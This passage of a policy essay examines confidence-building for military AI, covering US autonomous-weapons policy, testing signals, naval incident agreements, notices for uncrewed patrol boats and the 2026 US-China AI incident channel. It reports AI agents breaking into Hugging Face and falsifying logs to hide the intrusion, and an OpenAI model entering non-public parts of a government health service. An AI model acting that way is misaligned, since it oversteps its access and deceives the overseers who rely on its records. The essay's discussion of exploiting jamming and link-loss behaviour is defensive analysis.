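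The policy is also changing. In January 2026 Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", which is nearly the opposite of the precautionary principle in the model practices. On 5 June President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, followed by annual reviews, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*. The deadline passed in early September, but in early December there was still no public sign of a new text.

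Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the short deadline, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing friendly troops or civilians so that the host country would restrict or expel US forces. His letter asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger (Gallego, 2026). If he is right, a government that lets a rival see how little it has tested its weapons gives that rival a reason to provoke a failure.

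Another memorandum, from September 2026, covers defences against drones, many of which use AI. It limits legal reviews of these weapons to 10 days once reviewers have the information they need, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This can formally coexist with the rule that a changed weapon needs new tests. But much will depend on who decides whether a change is "material", and that person now has to worry about being blamed for a delay.

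The Pentagon still calls for AI testing and publishes rules about it. The June memorandum calls for tests of AI systems' security and reliability, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Rules that took effect on 8 September treat AI-written code as unverified and require a person to approve any AI-made change to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record which models and significant datasets they used to write or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. But the targeting guidance revised in April, which foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor it, has not been published, although it is unclassified. The only public edition dates from 2018, according to NDTV.

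Directive 3000.09 is therefore still a fair guide to what American officials are supposed to do with autonomous weapons. But a foreign navy would be unwise to assume either that they always follow it or that they don't, because nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many weapons have passed or failed the review.

### Why a rival may not believe it

Even if a state's published testing rules are accurate, a rival may learn little from them, because a careless state could publish the same ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival navy tests its boats properly. Suppose also that every careful navy would announce that it does, and so would 95% of careless ones. After hearing the announcement, the observer should raise the probability only to about 51%.

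An observer would normally want to check what a state publishes about its testing, but this is unusually hard with software. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare the problem with checking compliance with the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads, and experts on both sides could agree on what the readings meant. Fujimoto and Benz know of no such measurement for AI. Researchers have made some progress in working out what happens inside neural networks, but not enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

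If the navy showed foreign officers its code, they would still have to trust that the boats were running the same code and that nobody would replace it later. The navy would also have revealed code it has good reason to keep secret.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this conflict between proof and secrecy is why states seldom agree to build fewer weapons, even though doing so could save them a great deal of money. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that each side is keeping its promise, but not so much that either side becomes easier to attack or defeat, and often no amount of monitoring does both. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, for example, inspections thorough enough to prove that banned weapons were gone could also expose the regime to its enemies. Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict among the great powers between the world wars and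 between the superpowers in the Cold War.

Their theory concerns limits on arms, but its logic also applies to a claim about testing, where the visits that both sides could accept may settle very little. Suppose the navy believes that foreign officers could work out how its boat chooses targets if they watched more than 100 live trials. The rival wants to see enough trials to support 99% reliability at 95% confidence, which takes 299 without a failure, so no number would satisfy both. If the rival were content with 95% reliability, 59 would be enough, and the two could agree. But that result would be consistent with a stray shot in almost 1 encounter in 20, or with none at all, so it would hardly help anyone judge whether a shot was ordered.

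Coe and Vaynman's argument allows for some disclosure. Rules and standards reveal few secrets, and a state can publish them without an inspector. The conflict between disclosure and secrecy becomes severe when a rival wants proof of how well a particular weapon performs.

### Evidence that costs something

A rival can also get evidence of whether a government tests properly, without seeing any code, by watching what it gives up to do so. A careless government would be less willing to pay testers, build test ranges or delay useful weapons. Suppose 60% of careful navies would hold back a new boat for a year because of faults found in trials, but only 10% of careless ones would. An observer who thought it 50% likely that a navy tests properly should raise that to about 86% after seeing it hold back a boat for this reason.

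The same reasoning can count against a government. If 10% of careful navies and 40% of careless ones would halve the staff of their test office, news of such a cut should lower the observer's estimate that a navy is careful from 50% to 20%. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why a Chinese analyst might give more weight to the American staff cuts than to the text of Directive 3000.09.

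Evidence that takes time or money to produce is still easy to misread. A boat may arrive late because a supplier went bankrupt, and a larger test budget may pay for more accurate gunfire without affecting stray shots. A new policy can also remove a signal. If American commanders approve counter-drone weapons within days because their orders describe delay as a risk, the speed is weak evidence of whether a particular weapon was ready.

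Some states reveal much more of this evidence than others, whether they want to or not. Foreign officers can read about American staff cuts in the press and about unfilled posts in a GAO report. GAO is in effect an outsider to which the Pentagon must give access, although it works for Congress and not for a rival. No comparable body reports publicly on the Chinese or Russian armed forces, and their published budgets do not show what they spend on testing AI. China could reveal more by publishing, for example, how many people test its autonomous boats and how many projects they have stopped. Such figures would give away little about the technology, but without an independent auditor, rivals would again have to take China's word for them.

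### How published rules help careful officials

Published rules can also be useful when no rival believes them. CNAS argues that they help officials inside a ministry who want more testing, and some American evidence supports this. GAO could not have counted how many projects departed from the tenets if the Pentagon had not written them down. Similarly, Gallego could point to specific safeguards in the text of Directive 3000.09 that a rushed update might remove. The tenets are weaker than the directive because they come from a memo. Alissa Czyz, who led the GAO review, described them as something the Pentagon had signalled "should be implemented", not as an instruction.

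Officials who want more testing also need to persuade colleagues who are in a hurry. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as AI that works in operations. That argument may appeal to commanders who care little about reassuring China. But like Horowitz's argument that militaries want systems that work, it gives a navy in a hurry little reason to run peacetime tests.

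Rules also need people to apply them. The Pentagon agreed with GAO that it should address its staff shortage and define the council's duties, but by 22 October it had done neither. Officials at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs the responsible AI division, had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the empty posts. Congress could make some of the rules harder to ignore by writing them into law, and a Senate panel has approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Even a law has limits, though, since Hegseth was able to halve the staff of the operational test office, which exists because Congress required it.

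## Explaining who commands autonomous systems and how they will behave

A navy can tell a rival who commands its autonomous patrol boats and how they will act near a foreign ship, even if it cannot prove how often they misfire. Some of these claims are easier to check than a test result because, as CNAS points out, outsiders can watch what a boat does. If a navy announces that its boats stay 500 metres away from crewed vessels, a foreign captain who meets one can measure the distance.

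### What an outsider needs to know

The most useful organisational facts are who may launch an autonomous boat, what it may do without human approval, what it does when it loses its radio link, whether its owner can recall it, and who is responsible for it.

A rival can better judge what an armed autonomous boat's presence means if it knows who has the authority to launch one. Four such boats off a contested reef reflect a fleet commander's decision if only the commander may send them into disputed waters, but they may reflect one captain's curiosity if any captain may send them. The rules on what a boat may do without human approval should cover gunfire and other actions that can look hostile, such as chasing a foreign ship or jamming its radio.

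Suppose a boat contacts its operators only once every six hours. A rival that knew this could keep its ships away for the first six hours of a ceasefire. But it could also capture the boat just after a check-in and have nearly six hours before anyone noticed.

A foreign navy needs to be able to reach, at any hour, an office with the power to stop an autonomous boat. It also needs to know which official will have to explain the boat's conduct afterwards.

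A navy can describe its rules accurately and still mislead others about what its people do. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, warns in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that the human role in many systems amounts to formal approval. Sun therefore wants human control to be demonstrable. A foreign captain could radio the operators, ask them to stop an uncrewed boat and see whether it stops. That would show that their link to the boat works, but not that a person approves each shot or even that a person answered the radio, since software could do that.

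### An incidents agreement for machines

CNAS proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement", a set of rules for how autonomous craft behave when they meet foreign forces, especially at sea and in the air. States could also agree to give notice of deployments in disputed areas and to set up a hotline for incidents. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but CNAS thinks states should put it in writing so that everyone knows what to expect.

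One of its models is prize law, which European states developed from the 12th century onwards to govern the capture of ships in wartime. A warship or privateer at sea was out of contact with its government for weeks, much like an autonomous boat without a communications link, so the rules had to specify in advance which ships it could attack and how it had to treat their crews.

The best rules are those that a state hurts itself by breaking. An army that kills prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. Prize law stopped working for submarines in the First World War because they had to surface to follow it, which made them easy to sink. Autonomous boats might face the same problem. A rule requiring them to identify themselves to every ship they meet would do little harm in peacetime, but following it in a war would give away their position. An agreement limited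 to peacetime encounters would have a better chance of lasting.

Colin Kahl, in the same publication as Sun, suggests a pledge of this limited kind. In routine peacetime encounters, neither the United States nor China would let any weapon fire without a person's explicit authorisation. A navy would be tempted to make an exception for uncrewed boats that have lost their communications links, because otherwise a rival could jam a boat and tow it away. Nobody outside the navy would know about the exception until a boat fired without authorisation.

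### Marks and lights

Paint, lights or radio signals could show how autonomous a craft is, but a navy will be tempted to mark its boats falsely if rivals respond to the marks. If foreign captains keep well clear of boats marked "autonomous", the navy can gain space by marking all its boats that way. If those captains feel freer to ram a boat that nobody is steering, the navy will mark all its boats as remotely controlled. A radio signal can carry more information than paint, such as whom to call, but anyone with a transmitter could imitate it, including a third party that wanted to start a fight.

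Even an honest mark can mislead if a craft loses the link to its operator. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop that CNAS held in 2023 on a draft of such rules. (Founders Pledge, which advises donors, helped pay for the project.) The draft covered all uncrewed craft because outsiders cannot tell from a distance whether a person or a program is steering. Many remotely piloted craft will probably also have software that takes over when the link fails. A boat marked "remotely controlled" might therefore become autonomous when someone jams it, which is when a foreign captain most needs to know what is steering. The mark "uncrewed" is less informative, but it is easier to check and remains true when the link fails.

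### Firing second

A state can also declare its rules without waiting for an agreement. In CNAS's example, a state announces that its autonomous craft will never fire first but will fire back. If every state did this and meant it, none would have a reason to let its craft fire first.

Even if both sides follow the rule, an error can start a fight. Suppose a boat wrongly detects incoming fire in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. If two such boats from rival navies meet, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 1 in 5,000, assuming that their errors are independent. The mistaken boat opens fire, and the other shoots back as declared. With four boats on each side, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,250, and all eight may end up firing. Boats that follow the rule will return fire without the hesitation a human crew might show.

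The navy also has to define what counts as being fired upon. Warning shots, water cannon, lasers and radio jamming are borderline cases. If the definition is precise, a rival that knows it can harass the boat without quite meeting it. If it is vague, each side can claim that the other fired first. The navy may also be tempted to cheat by firing first, because the first shot may decide a fight between small boats and the navy can blame a sensor afterwards.

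Some threats are hard to believe. CNAS gives the example of a state claiming that a machine will start a war if provoked and that its leaders could not stop it.

### Areas closed to machines

States could agree to keep autonomous craft out of demilitarised zones, airliner routes or waters that several countries claim. Agreement would be hardest to reach for the places where this would help most, because a government that withdraws its boats from a disputed reef may seem to be giving up its claim.

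If a ban covered only autonomous boats, a navy could say that its boats were remotely controlled, and nobody could prove otherwise. A ban on all uncrewed vessels would be easier to check for surface vessels, although a navy could put one sailor aboard each boat and still let software control the gun. Uncrewed submarines would be much harder to detect.

As a milder option, rivals could require a person to approve every shot around a disputed reef. Both could keep their boats there, so neither would have to weaken its claim. The 1989 American-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities offers a precedent. It provides for "Special Caution Areas", in which neither side may hamper the other's operations in a hazardous way, according to the U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008).

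### A notice for disputed waters

Suppose a navy plans to send four armed uncrewed boats to a reef that a rival also claims, and gives notice five days ahead. The table shows lines its officers might draft.

| Line in the draft | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Four armed uncrewed boats will patrol within 10 nautical miles of the reef from 3 to 9 May. | Reassuring | The rival is less likely to mistake their arrival for a surprise attack. It could send ships to wait for them, but it would probably have spotted the boats anyway. |
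| Each boat is grey, 12 metres long and shows a flashing amber light. | Reassuring | Foreign crews can recognise the boats. |
| The boats will stay at least 500 metres from crewed vessels. | Reassuring, but partly exploitable | Any captain can check it. A fishing fleet could also use it to herd the boats away from the reef. |
| The boats operate under responsible human control. | Useless | Every navy would say this. |
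| They fire only if an officer on the command ship approves. | Reassuring until a boat misfires | The rival would then take an accident for an order. |
| A boat that loses its link will lock its weapons and leave slowly. | Reassuring, but partly exploitable | It explains why a silent boat is moving. It also shows that jamming will drive the boats off. |
| It will do so after 90 seconds without a signal, and head for a point 12 miles north. | Exploitable | The rival learns how long to jam the boat and where to collect it. |
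| Approval to fire usually takes four minutes. | Exploitable | An attacker learns how much time it has. |
| The duty officer on this radio channel can stop all four boats at any hour. | Reassuring | The rival can call and ask for a demonstration. |
| This notice does not affect our claim to the reef. | Useless for safety | The government may refuse to send the notice without it. |

The navy should delete the two exploitable lines. It should also reword the line about the officer's approval to say that the boats are *designed* to fire only with approval and that a fault could still cause one to fire without it.

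The notice would be more useful if the navy sent one before every such patrol, because an unannounced boat would then stand out. But the navy could then no longer send boats quietly without causing alarm. A navy that planned an attack could also announce it as a patrol, so the rival would be unwise to relax completely.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The closest precedent dates from the Cold War, when American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after making several close passes of an American aircraft carrier, and its whole crew died. The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1971 and 1972. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, sets out its main provisions:

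- Ships keep clear of each other and do not hinder the other side's formations or flight operations.
- Ships on surveillance keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering" the ships they watch.
- Neither side simulates attacks, fires objects towards passing ships or shines lights on their bridges.
- Ships in sight of each other use agreed signals.

The two sides also agreed to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, to report incidents through their naval attachés and to meet every year, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

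The agreement seems to have worked. Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days around one American ship, as Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. Some officials wanted to postpone the annual meeting, but a legal adviser argued that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and it went ahead. The US navy secretary, John Lehman, said in 1983 that when Americans complained at these meetings about a pattern of harassment, it stopped. After Soviet complaints, the US Navy had also changed how its aircraft approached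 Soviet bombers.

The agreement does not fully explain the fall from 100 to 40. Those figures are second-hand, and relations were improving generally at the time. Redden and Saunders report in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (2012) that incidents had also dropped sharply in late 1968 and 1969, before any agreement, and then risen again. They think the two governments agreed mainly because they feared escalation. It also helped that each now sent spy ships near the other's coast, so both stood to lose from harassment. The meetings continued long after relations stopped improving. After missing 2020 because of the pandemic, the two navies met again in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

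During the negotiations, a Soviet interpreter said privately that naval leaders doubted whether some of their young captains had the maturity or skill to operate close to American ships. Those doubts gave the Soviets a reason to want rules. A navy with similar doubts about the software on its autonomous boats has the same reason, even if it distrusts its rival.

The wording would need more work because, as the U.S. Naval Institute notes, the 1972 text describes proper conduct in general terms instead of fixing distances. An experienced captain knows what "embarrassing" another ship means, but the designers of a boat that runs on fixed rules need a distance in metres. If the navies publish that distance, each learns exactly how close it can come to the other's boats. The boats would also need a way to read and send the agreed signals, which captains exchange by flag, lamp and radio.

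### Why the rules worked less well with China

In 1998 the United States and China signed a maritime safety agreement that set up regular meetings much like the American-Soviet ones, but it had no detailed rules of conduct. Redden and Saunders write that American officers wanted to use the meetings to work out procedures for ships and aircraft, while the Chinese side wanted to discuss wider political and military questions. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and the Chinese pilot died. In 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, the *Impeccable*.

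A 2014 memorandum supplied the missing rules for encounters at sea and in the air, but dangerous encounters continued. The U.S. Air Force's *U.S. Focuses on Deterrence as China Raises Stakes in Indo-Pacific* reports that the United States counted more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of its aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, which a Pentagon official said was more than in the previous decade. The count comes from one side and depends on what that side considers risky. *China's air and maritime coercion*, a tracker run by the Australian research institute ASPI, reports that the Pentagon later found such intercepts had become less common. The 2014 rules applied throughout, so they don't explain either change.

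Redden and Saunders had already argued in 2012 that the rules were adequate and that the problem was China's motives. China regards American surveillance near its coast as illegal and hostile, and harasses the ships and aircraft to discourage the missions by making them riskier. Explaining how to avoid risk does not help when a government is creating it on purpose, so a notice about patrol boats will do little good if the rival wants a collision. Uncrewed boats might weaken this form of pressure, since no American sailor would be in danger, or they might encourage it, since ramming one seems less serious.

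Pedrozo adds that civilian and law-enforcement vessels, including fishing boats, carried out most of the Chinese harassment at sea, and a navy-to-navy agreement would not bind them. A state could likewise give its autonomous boats to its coast guard. Pedrozo also opposed an agreement because it would treat China's navy as the equal of America's. That argument is much weaker now, since China had no aircraft carrier in service when he wrote and has several today.

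The 2014 memorandum's definition of "military vessel" also seems to exclude uncrewed craft, according to Founders Pledge. The definition refers to other texts, and one of them, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, describes a warship as having a crew. Closing this gap would be fairly easy and would reveal no secrets.

Talks can also stop, and an annual review like the American-Soviet one is of little use if one side won't attend. In 2023 the American commander in the Indo-Pacific said he had been asking for two and a half years to speak to two Chinese counterparts, without success, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

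### The Vienna Document and the EU's AI law

The Vienna Document is broader. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia and the United States, use it to exchange data every year on their forces, plans and budgets. They also explain hazardous incidents and show each other new types of major weapons.

The 2011 version of the Vienna Document does not cover military AI, but *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) argues that states could voluntarily extend its methods to do so. They could report what they spend on military AI and how they plan to use it, name contacts for incidents, and demonstrate new equipment. For example, an army could show foreign officers how an armoured vehicle navigates by itself without revealing its software. Miotto concentrates on equipment because he doubts that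 states would admit weaknesses in their software or let others inspect it.

Miotto reasons that if a neighbour sends an AI-equipped surveillance drone to the border, a government may care more about why it is there than about how well it works. This is fair until the drone crosses the border, when the government needs to know how the drone tends to fail. A demonstration under favourable conditions will not show that. Miotto's study leaves out warships because the document does not cover them, so a patrol boat would need separate rules.

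The larger problem is political. Russia stopped sharing its data under the document in 2023, during its war against Ukraine. Miotto does not expect members to update the document soon, and suggests that willing states go ahead on their own. That could produce good habits and useful reporting forms, but it would mostly inform states that are not each other's main worry.

Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, is more optimistic about what states can do without verification. She distinguishes measures that deal with capabilities, such as data exchange and inspections, from measures that deal with behaviour, such as hotlines and regular talks, and thinks the behavioural measures can build trust even when nobody can check the software. The 1972 agreement partly supports her, because each navy could see how the other's ships behaved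 without inspecting them. It is harder to observe who approves a shot, so trust in that promise would have to rest on something else.

Romansky draws four lessons from the European Union's AI Act of 2024: turn principles into practical requirements, concentrate on risks, involve companies and researchers as well as governments, and fund an oversight body. The Act exempts military systems, and the EU can enforce it with fines, which nobody can impose on a rival navy. The lessons about principles and risks carry over best. Rivals could require notices like the one above for armed boats in disputed waters, but not for unarmed supply boats near their own ports, instead of promising "responsible human control" for everything. An oversight body could collect the notices and record which ones proved accurate, but only if both navies were willing to let it publish the results.

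## Warning each other about incidents

A navy can give advance notice of what its patrol boats will do. If one of them fires on a foreign patrol by mistake, the navy has to send a different message within minutes or hours to admit that something went wrong. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for messages about AI incidents, although neither has said publicly whether the channel covers weapons.

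Before such a warning can help, someone has to detect the incident, report it inside the country, judge it serious enough to tell the rival, and write the message. The rival then has to check the message and reply.

### Finding out and reporting it at home

If an uncrewed boat contacts its operators every six hours and fires just after a check-in, its victims will know about the shot nearly six hours before its owner does. Once two countries have promised to report accidents, silence during those hours looks like a sign that the shot was deliberate, so in this case the promise could make matters worse. The owner could explain beforehand that it may take six hours to notice an incident, but that would also help a rival that wanted to capture the boat.

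The owner's records may also be false. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in, according to a Reuters report relayed by VOA. A navy that put such agents in charge of a boat would need a separate recorder that the agents could not alter.

Errors in analysis are harder to notice than shots. In the spring of 2026, a US military analyst used a chatbot to help assess a Chinese ship and wrongly concluded that it was carrying nuclear materials. The conclusion went up the chain of command as finished intelligence, and American aircraft were reportedly in the air to intercept the ship before anyone caught the mistake, according to Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war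 between the US and China* attributes the story to sources connected to the US military who spoke to CNN. Nobody could have warned China before the mistake was caught, because nobody knew there was anything to report.

Whoever detects an incident must then tell someone with the authority to call the rival. Crews may not report it for fear of blame, and companies for fear of losing contracts. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Navies can already report incidents through the chain of command, but this works only if someone is monitoring the AI system, and such monitoring was not guaranteed in some of the Pentagon projects in the GAO survey.

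### Deciding what is serious enough

Triolo thinks one likely trigger for a notice would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close.

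These thresholds can lead to different decisions about whether to send a notice. OpenAI reported that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have called for a notice, but Chan's probably would not.

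Neither threshold suits the patrol boat very well. A burst fired into empty water doesn't harm anyone or break into a website, but it could still start a fight. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into deliberate attacks that use AI and accidents or unexpected behavior during AI research. A misfire by a boat already in service is neither. Sisson adds that both countries' leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure.

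A low threshold would reveal more than the individual incidents. Suppose a navy reports every unintended shot and sends 20 reports in a year when the rival's ships log 10,000 encounters with its boats. The rival can work out that the boats misfire about once in 500 encounters, a figure the navy may have refused to publish. That figure would help the rival interpret the next shot, but also help it plan an attack. Frequent notices might also become so routine that nobody reads them carefully. With a very high threshold, the channel could go unused for years, and the first officers to use it would have to learn how during a crisis.

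A sensible rule might be to warn a rival about any military incident that it has probably seen and could mistake for an ordered act. Such a warning reveals relatively little, because the rival already knows that something happened. A navy could keep quiet about a misfire on its own test range, although the rival would then learn nothing from it.

### Writing the message

Suppose the foreign government will decide how to respond an hour after the shot. If the navy needs 20 minutes to learn of the shot, 30 to get the ministry's approval and 20 to draft and translate a message, its warning will arrive 10 minutes too late. If the ministry had approved a standard text in advance, the duty officer could send it about 25 minutes after the shot.

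This first message could give the time and place of the shot, state whether the boat has stopped, and name an officer to call. It should leave out the cause, because nobody is likely to know it yet. If a navy blames its software in the first hour and learns a week later that a lieutenant gave the order, it will find it harder to convince anyone next time. The message should also describe what the boat did and avoid the phrase "loss of control", which the American and Chinese glossaries define differently.

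The later explanation is riskier for the sender. Suppose the navy writes that its boat mistook a fishing rod for a rifle at 300 metres in fog. The rival learns roughly how well the boat's sensors work in fog, that the software looks for rifles, and how to provoke the boat into firing again. If the navy writes only that the boat misidentified an object and will stay in port until engineers fix the fault, it gives away much less, but the rival has less reason to believe the explanation.

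A notice can also expose the sender's intelligence work. Telling China about the chatbot's mistake would have revealed that the United States was watching the ship, that it had nearly intercepted the ship, and that an analyst had relied on a chatbot. Even the timing can reveal something, since a notice that arrives three minutes after a shot shows that the boat had a working link to its operators.

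### Checking and replying

The rival can compare the notice with what its own crew and sensors recorded, but those records rarely show why the boat fired. The problem is worse for an intrusion into a computer network. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

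The owner could offer the boat's log as evidence. To show that nobody alters the log during the investigation, the owner could immediately send the rival a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file. The rival could not reconstruct the log from the hash, but any change to the log would produce a different hash. If the owner later showed the log to foreign investigators, they could check it against the original hash. The hash would not prove that the log was accurate when the hash was computed, and the owner might never agree to show the log.

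The rival can simply reply that it has received the message and will hold fire while it investigates. A reply can also reveal information. Answering "our radar shows the same thing", for example, reveals that the radar covers that stretch of water. The person who answers needs enough authority to promise that a warship will hold back, which a clerk passing on messages does not have. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told the news agency AFP that one of the real questions about the American-Chinese channel is "who sits at each end".

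### The American-Chinese channel

The talks that led to the channel began with a concern about who could get advanced models. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that discussions would cover how to keep these models away from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor. On 20 September, in New York, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion. Bessent compared the alert system with other cross-border activities, where he thought it important to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to War on the Rocks.

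Trump and Xi agreed to the idea at their Washington summit a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts, which are almost identical apart from the White House's new name for AI. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

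Neither account defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what kind of notification each side would give. Trump wanted to limit what the United States shared, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News.

Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. It says he also expected them to set up a direct channel through which each could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. One aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and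 China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes points out that China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed testing or human control among the topics for the dialogue.

The phrase "its models" is a problem because anyone can download many of the leading Chinese models, so an attack that uses one may have nothing to do with the Chinese government. Yet Bessent said on 20 November that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). A Chinese official who reported such an attack through the channel would be supplying evidence for that accusation.

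### What the November talks settled

Bessent planned to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and the emergency channel with Vice Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen. The two had already agreed in principle to coordinate, but their talks had produced few tangible results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). The United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

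The summit produced no major breakthrough. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks. Frudd writes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but the White House did not answer a request for details. The public accounts contain few specifics beyond the loosely worded understanding on human involvement in military decisions. They do not establish whether the channel is open, what would trigger a notice, or who would receive one. Trump and Xi will have another chance to settle these questions when they meet in Miami later in December.

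The channel concerns advanced AI in general, and its military scope is unclear. War on the Rocks describes the September proposal as a mechanism for AI-related "national security incidents", which could include a misfire. But the treasury secretary leads the American side of the talks, and officials and experts mostly give examples involving laboratories, websites and hospitals.

The two militaries have separate talks. Their working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and their maritime safety group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that they are also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but that progress has been slow because US officials disagree about it. If an autonomous boat fired, an officer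 might be unsure whether to report a naval incident, an AI incident or both. The governments could solve this by agreeing to report any use of force through the military channel, with AI specialists on call at both ends.

Triolo thinks the AI channel would need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. They would understand why an AI agent had broken into a website, but would be less useful in the first hour after a shooting at sea, when the most urgent task is reaching someone who can stop the boats.

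Even people who favour the talks have modest expectations. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can support. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic goal was for the two governments to start discussing how each sees the risks. Even discussing incidents that are already public could be useful, because both sides could practise on cases where they have little left to hide.

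### Hotlines and risk reduction centres

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to War on the Rocks, American leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculations, and President Obama used it in 2016 to warn Moscow about election interference.

These cases show that rivals will use such a line in a serious crisis, but they only partly resemble an AI incident. In 1967 and 1973, both governments could see the war and needed to explain their intentions. In 2016, Obama was complaining about what Russia had done. No government in these cases volunteered that one of its own machines had failed. That is harder to do, because the sender admits a weakness and may have to pay for the damage.

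The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a closer model for the patrol boat case. Under a 1987 agreement, the two countries put one in the US State Department and the other in the Soviet Ministry of Defense. Permanent offices like these can handle incidents too small to involve a president, and officials who exchange routine messages know that the line works. The centers later took on cyber crises, and an American-Chinese military line could take on AI incidents in the same way, provided the two governments first finish the memorandum.

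The idea of combining a hotline with regular incident reports for AI also has a more recent forerunner. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) lists the measures they identified, beginning with crisis hotlines and incident sharing and including joint exercises and shared test results.

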